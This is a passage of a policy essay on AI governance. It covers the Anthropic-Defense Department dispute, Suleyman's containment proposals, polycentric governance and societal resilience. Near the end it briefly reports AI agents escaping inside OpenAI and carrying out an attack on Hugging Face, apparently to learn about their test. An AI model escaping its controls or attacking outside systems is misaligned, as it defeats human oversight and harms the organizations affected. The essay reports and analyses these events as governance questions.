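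Pax Silica is the multilateral arrangement in the table most shaped by security thinking, because its purpose is to protect supply chains, and it has two dozen members. Governments can therefore form large groups under a national-security framing, which seems to affect who joins more than how many do. China is not in Pax Silica, and no Western country has joined China's organization. Some specialists at the July discussion feared that the two groups would further divide the world into two camps. Only the bilateral dialogue and the UN meeting include both the United States and China.

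The claim is more accurate about shared threats. The United States and China have found common ground mainly on dangers that neither can blame entirely on the other, such as an AI incident or a machine deciding to use nuclear weapons. But talks about a shared threat don't have to be limited to a small group. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a nonbinding declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

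The record better fits the claim that when governments treat AI as a contest, broad agreements tend to split into separate agreements among rival groups of countries, and cooperation between the groups shrinks to a few dangers that both fear. Even this claim may give too much weight to how officials talk, since the rivalry between the United States and China might have produced the same groups regardless of the framing.

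### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

National-security policy has also put pressure on companies' own rules. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's policy for the department had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

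In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department demanded a contract that would allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

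Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3 under a law Congress wrote to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. On March 4, the official whose memo had justified the designation wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

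Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation along with the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It had also abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude once the military was using it.

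A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable, took seriously his warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same court had refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

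On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they probably would, because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation that the panel upheld remains in force. In the terms of Buzan and his colleagues, the government asked two audiences to accept an extraordinary measure, and only one has accepted it so far.

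The government's side has a serious argument. Elected officials should decide how a country fights, and a military that depends on a supplier has to know that the product will work in an emergency. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the much broader penalties.

The restrictions were a weak safeguard because they existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop a prohibited use. The dispute's effect on other companies could matter more. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that wants federal customers now has a strong reason not to set such limits. Even so, several technology trade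 groups and employees of OpenAI and Google have filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse.

The case has not directly weakened any company's safety framework. A developer could drop its restrictions on military use and still test its models for dangerous capabilities. The damage would be greater if companies concluded that they could lose government business over any safeguard that officials found inconvenient.

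According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to require human involvement in starting major military operations. This requirement is weaker than Anthropic's rule because a person could start an operation in which machines choose whom to kill. Still, the administration was willing to discuss this principle with a rival state after blacklisting an American company for defending a similar one.

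## Whether the layers can be made to work together, and whether they should

In the dispute over Claude, a company, a government department and two federal courts disagreed about what safety required, and nobody had the job of reconciling them. Suleyman's tenth step assumes that somebody could do that job. Mitcham and Fuchs, who reviewed his book for Issues in Science and Technology, doubt that such a coordinator exists, and if one did, its power might be as worrying as the technology.

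### Who would do the coordinating

Mitcham and Fuchs noticed that the "we" in Suleyman's proposals sometimes means him and his coauthor, sometimes AI researchers and entrepreneurs, and sometimes all scientists and engineers, the West or humanity. They ask whether anyone can imagine the European Union or the United States as the model for a global commonwealth, and whether any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere.

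The objection to the Apollo comparison is based on the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. On this view, an international AI safety program is a "wicked problem", a planners' term for a problem that people define differently and that changes with each attempt to solve it.

This objection is only partly fair to Suleyman. Building a monitor that catches a misbehaving AI agent is an engineering task, and more money and staff would probably help. But engineers can't settle how much risk is acceptable, who pays for a delay or who may inspect whom, and companies, legislatures and governments fight over those questions. The objection is therefore stronger against the tenth step than against the first.

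Suleyman concedes in the book that "there is no functional 'we' here" and answers "let's build one", mainly through popular movements. Noema's *Containing AI In Open Societies* quotes his view that humanity's central problem this century is how to nurture "sufficient legitimate political power and wisdom".

A movement can make politicians want to act, but it can't easily tell them what to do when a chip control gets in the way of a treaty. Some of its members may want AI stopped, while others want their own country to build it first and safely. Relying on a movement for coordination is also slightly circular, because the steps need a coordinator and one of them is supposed to produce it. So far, people have organized only for particular purposes, as the companies that signed the Seoul commitments and the two governments that agreed on an incident channel did. None of these groups can direct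 the others.

Layers can sometimes fit together without a coordinator. Nobody coordinated California, New York and Illinois, yet a developer can use much the same safety framework in all three because the later legislatures borrowed from California. Copying works well between similar governments, but it is much less likely to align a company's rules, a state's laws and a treaty with China.

### The dilemma of central authority

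Suppose Suleyman's movements succeeded and created someone able to align every layer. That would raise a different objection:

1. Aligning every layer requires a strong central authority.
2. Strong central authority over such a powerful technology is itself a serious danger.
3. A fully coherent containment program would therefore bring about part of what it is meant to prevent.

Suleyman fears this outcome too. The publisher's description of his book with Bhaskar contrasts unprecedented harms with "overbearing surveillance", and the glossary defines the "narrow path" between them as a balance of openness and closure. But in 2023 Axios also quoted his call for "an overarching lock" that would unite engineering, ethics and regulation, and someone would have to control that lock.

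There is a good case for the second premise. To stop every dangerous project, an authority would have to know what every large data center was doing and be able to shut any of them down. The same powers would let it spy on its opponents, license its friends and keep the strongest models for itself.

A central containment agency could also be wrong. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers the extreme case of a superintelligent AI that governs people, and concludes that putting one authority at the top would create a catastrophic single point of failure. The paper cites the political scientist James Scott, who traced disasters of government to four conditions combined: a state that tries to impose order on society, excessive faith in rational planning, the power to carry out the plan, and a public too weak to resist. A human containment agency might not meet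 all four, but one that could overrule companies, legislatures and treaty partners would have a great deal of power and few people able to resist it.

How much a central authority helps or harms depends on whether one working layer is enough for containment or every layer must work. In a hypothetical program, five layers each fail 20% of the time, independently. A central authority would cut each layer's own failure rate to 10% but add a 5% chance of misdirecting all five at once.

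| | Failure without the authority | Failure with it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer can prevent the harm | 0.03% | 5% |
| All five layers have to work | 67% | 44% |

With these invented numbers, the authority makes a set of backups much less reliable and a chain of dependent layers considerably more reliable. Central direction therefore helps most where one layer can't work without another, as when inspectors need a treaty to let them in. It does the most harm where people have designed two layers not to fail in the same way.

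### Governance without a center

The first premise is weaker. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying polycentric systems, in which many independent bodies make decisions but take account of each other. When she began, reformers considered the many small governments of American metropolitan areas chaotic and wanted to merge them. Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighborhoods and never found a large one that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to citizens. Larger agencies did better at support services, such as radio communication and crime laboratories.

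AI regulators could share expensive computers and an incident database while each keeping its own inspectors. If they also shared their tests, they would all miss the same dangers.

Independent bodies don't cooperate automatically. In laboratory games that Ostrom ran with Roy Gardner and James Walker, eight players drew on a common resource and tended to overuse it. When the players could pay to fine each other but couldn't talk, they used the fines so heavily that the cost outweighed the benefit. Groups that talked and agreed on their own system of fines did much better, earning about 90% of the best possible return.

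In a related experiment in Colombia, researchers told some villagers that a new rule limited how much they could harvest from a forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. These villagers took more than villagers who had no rule but could talk to each other. This suggests that weak outside enforcement is a poor substitute for an agreement, but it doesn't prove that the rule undermined voluntary restraint, because no group had both the rule and the discussion.

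Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied these ideas to climate change, a problem as large as AI. She argued that doing nothing until governments agree on a treaty maximizes the risk, and pointed to emissions cuts that cities, states and the European Union were already making. In her account, people make sacrifices without an outside enforcer when they understand the problem, know who else is involved and can come to trust each other.

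She acknowledged that such systems can fail when factories move to places with looser rules or when some countries leave the work to others. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies could earn credits for cutting emissions in developing countries, and consultants checked the cuts. A study of 93 projects found that in most cases the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each project. Some companies apparently started making a polluting gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it. AI auditors whom developers choose and pay could fail in much the same way.

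Ostrom still thought a treaty was necessary, and global carbon dioxide emissions were higher in 2024 than when she wrote. The climate case is evidence that useful work can start without a central authority, but it provides little evidence that such work will be enough.

Keohane and Victor reached a similar view by studying international agreements in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010 working paper; 2011 journal article). A regime complex is a loosely linked set of agreements with no hierarchy. Keohane and Victor expect a single comprehensive regime only when nearly all the most powerful states want similar things. They admit that a comprehensive regime would be better if it were legitimate, adaptable and effective, but warn against comparing real complexes with an ideal that no government can bring about.

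A single regime also has a monopoly, so its mistakes are hard to correct. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the Kyoto credits didn't represent real emissions cuts, and the United Nations process could not fix the scheme. Keohane and Victor would let governments set competing standards for credits and see which worked.

They judge a regime complex by six criteria. The first is coherence, which they define almost exactly as Suleyman does, as parts that are compatible and reinforce each other. The others are accountability, effectiveness, clear rules, political durability, and rules that follow the science and can change with it. The climate agreements of 1997 to 2008 did badly on all six, so the criteria describe a good complex more than what governments had achieved.

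Pollution from oil tankers is a more encouraging case. After governments agreed on rules in the 1970s, compliance rose sharply, even without a global enforcement agency, because major ports could turn away ships that broke them. This worked because tankers need ports, so it would carry over to AI only where a developer badly needs something that several careful governments control, such as their markets or chips.

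AI governance already has no center. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a study of more than a hundred institutions that found no hierarchy and little division of labor among them. Dissatisfied states can also create rival institutions to contest existing rules. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes uniform global standards with binding enforcement as unrealistic while governments mistrust each other. It recommends interoperability instead, meaning that countries would keep their own rules but make them compatible, for example by reporting incidents in the same format.

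This approach suits some uses of AI better than others. According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a model of overlapping institutions fits the governance of commercial AI reasonably well, but military AI belongs to rival blocs that share no rules.

A deeper difference between most climate policy and the worst AI risks is whether partial participation helps. Every ton of carbon that a city doesn't emit helps a little, whatever its neighbors do, but if one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, the care taken by others would not make up for it. Keohane and Victor describe a similar problem in climate policy, cooling the planet by deflecting sunlight. A single country might be able to do it alone, so governments would need to make action harder instead of encouraging it.

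The first premise is therefore false for most of a containment program and partly true for a small part. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly separates preventing catastrophic concentrations of power, which needs coordination, from other choices, where societies gain from trying different things. Stopping a lone developer from building something catastrophic probably needs rules that nobody can escape, but whistleblower laws, audit methods and safety research can work without such rules. The dilemma would be much less severe if the authority's powers covered only the largest training runs and several governments had to approve their use, though those governments would first have to agree to share the powers.

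### Useful and wasteful friction

Some conflicts between layers make people safer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post about the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that the public learned only in August that OpenAI's summer incidents were much worse than the first announcements had implied. The public learned this partly because of METR's investigation. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin's ruling exposed retaliation that the Defense Department had presented as a security measure.

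A state law stricter than the national one can provide protection while the national government hesitates, but being stricter doesn't guarantee that it will. California and a group of northeastern states both limited greenhouse gases when Congress would not. Keohane and Victor expected California's system to last, but thought permit prices in the northeastern system were too low to change behavior much.

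*From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a general reason to value such conflicts. When several bodies can each block a decision, it is harder for anyone to capture the whole system. But these bodies can also block good decisions. The UN climate convention went for years without formal voting procedures because adopting them required unanimous consent and oil exporters refused. For more than a decade, Kazakhstan asked to join the countries with binding emission limits so that it could trade permits, but the treaty's procedures kept it out.

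A conflict between layers is a check worth keeping if some error or abuse would go unexamined when one side gave way. If an exception, a shared form or a deadline would end the conflict and leave nothing unexamined, the conflict only wastes protection. Even a good check can be dangerous if it suspends a precaution for months while the two sides settle.

| Conflict | What would go unexamined if one side gave way | What happens in the meantime | Judgment |
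|---|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's own account | METR publishes, with redactions | Useful |
| The courts and the Defense Department over Anthropic | Officials' use of security powers against a critic | One designation stays in force | Useful but slow |
| A strict state law and a weaker national one | Conduct that only the state law covers | Companies follow the stricter rule | Useful if the state enforces it |
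| The June export order and Britain's AI testers | Very little, since both governments want the models tested | The testers can lose access | Wasteful |
| Kazakhstan and the climate treaty's procedures | Whether Kazakhstan wanted an easy limit so it could sell spare permits | Kazakhstan has no binding limit | Mostly wasteful, since a short review would do |

This test doesn't settle the conflict between chip controls and talks with China. Neither checks the other. Each protects against a different danger, so a government has to compare the risk of giving up one with the risk of giving up the other.

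People will also apply the test in their own favor, since a developer can call any second audit a duplicate and an agency can defend any form as a safeguard. Exercises with planted flaws would help too. An auditor who misses the same planted flaws as the company's staff is probably redundant, but one who catches planted flaws the staff miss, and still rarely finds real ones, may be deterring the company from cutting corners.

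### Resilience instead of control

Another response to the coordination problem is to rely less on controlling the technology. In his 2023 review for Diplomatic Courier, Huminski suggested that, because of politics and rivalry, governments might be able to contain only the damage from AI, not AI itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop a similar idea into a research program. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central.

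Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can work from paper records is more resilient to a cyberattack, and a country that can make vaccines quickly is more resilient to an engineered disease. Measures like these help whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. They also work if every capability test has missed the danger, whereas safety frameworks, laws and treaties all depend on those tests.

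Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, which leaves time to adapt. They regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, slow clinical trials will still hold back the benefits, so they would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient. They criticize both people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who want to keep every institution as it is.

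Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence about the pace of change is that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but less rapidly on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. This is a sensible thing to measure, but the results only show what the agents could do at the time, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

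Critics doubt that there will be time to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that AI may be very different from ordinary technologies and that governance and alignment are urgent. It is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

*The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which predates the 2026 proposal, makes the strongest case that resilience would come too late. It sets out the view of researchers at MIRI, an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building one with anything like current methods is human extinction. In the game of Go, AI went in one year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing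 one. If AI made a similar jump in science or warfare, organizations that take years to adapt could not catch up. On this view, only aggressive policy before anyone builds such a system can help, because nobody would be left to recover afterward.

Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. An outside company noticed the intrusion and recovered, as advocates of resilience would hope. But Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May, about two months earlier, and the agents seem to have wanted information about their test rather than lasting damage. The company might not have recovered so easily from an attack by a more capable system with worse aims.

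Much of the disagreement is about how much of the risk comes from disasters that people couldn't recover from. If the share were one-fifth, even perfect resilience would leave that fifth untouched, and it includes the worst outcomes. MIRI's researchers think unrecoverable disasters make up by far the larger part of the risk. Kapoor and colleagues expect changes slow enough for institutions to manage, but they still include alignment in a broad portfolio of defenses.

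Resilience and containment can reinforce each other. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, and chip controls or a pause in development would be more useful if hospitals, banks and software companies used that time to prepare. But resilience could also weaken containment if developers and governments took greater risks because they trusted others to deal with the damage, as NASA did when it trusted Challenger's second seal to hold if the first failed. A hospital can back up its own records, but reforming drug regulators or preparing several countries for the same epidemic would still take some of the coordination that Mitcham and Fuchs found missing.
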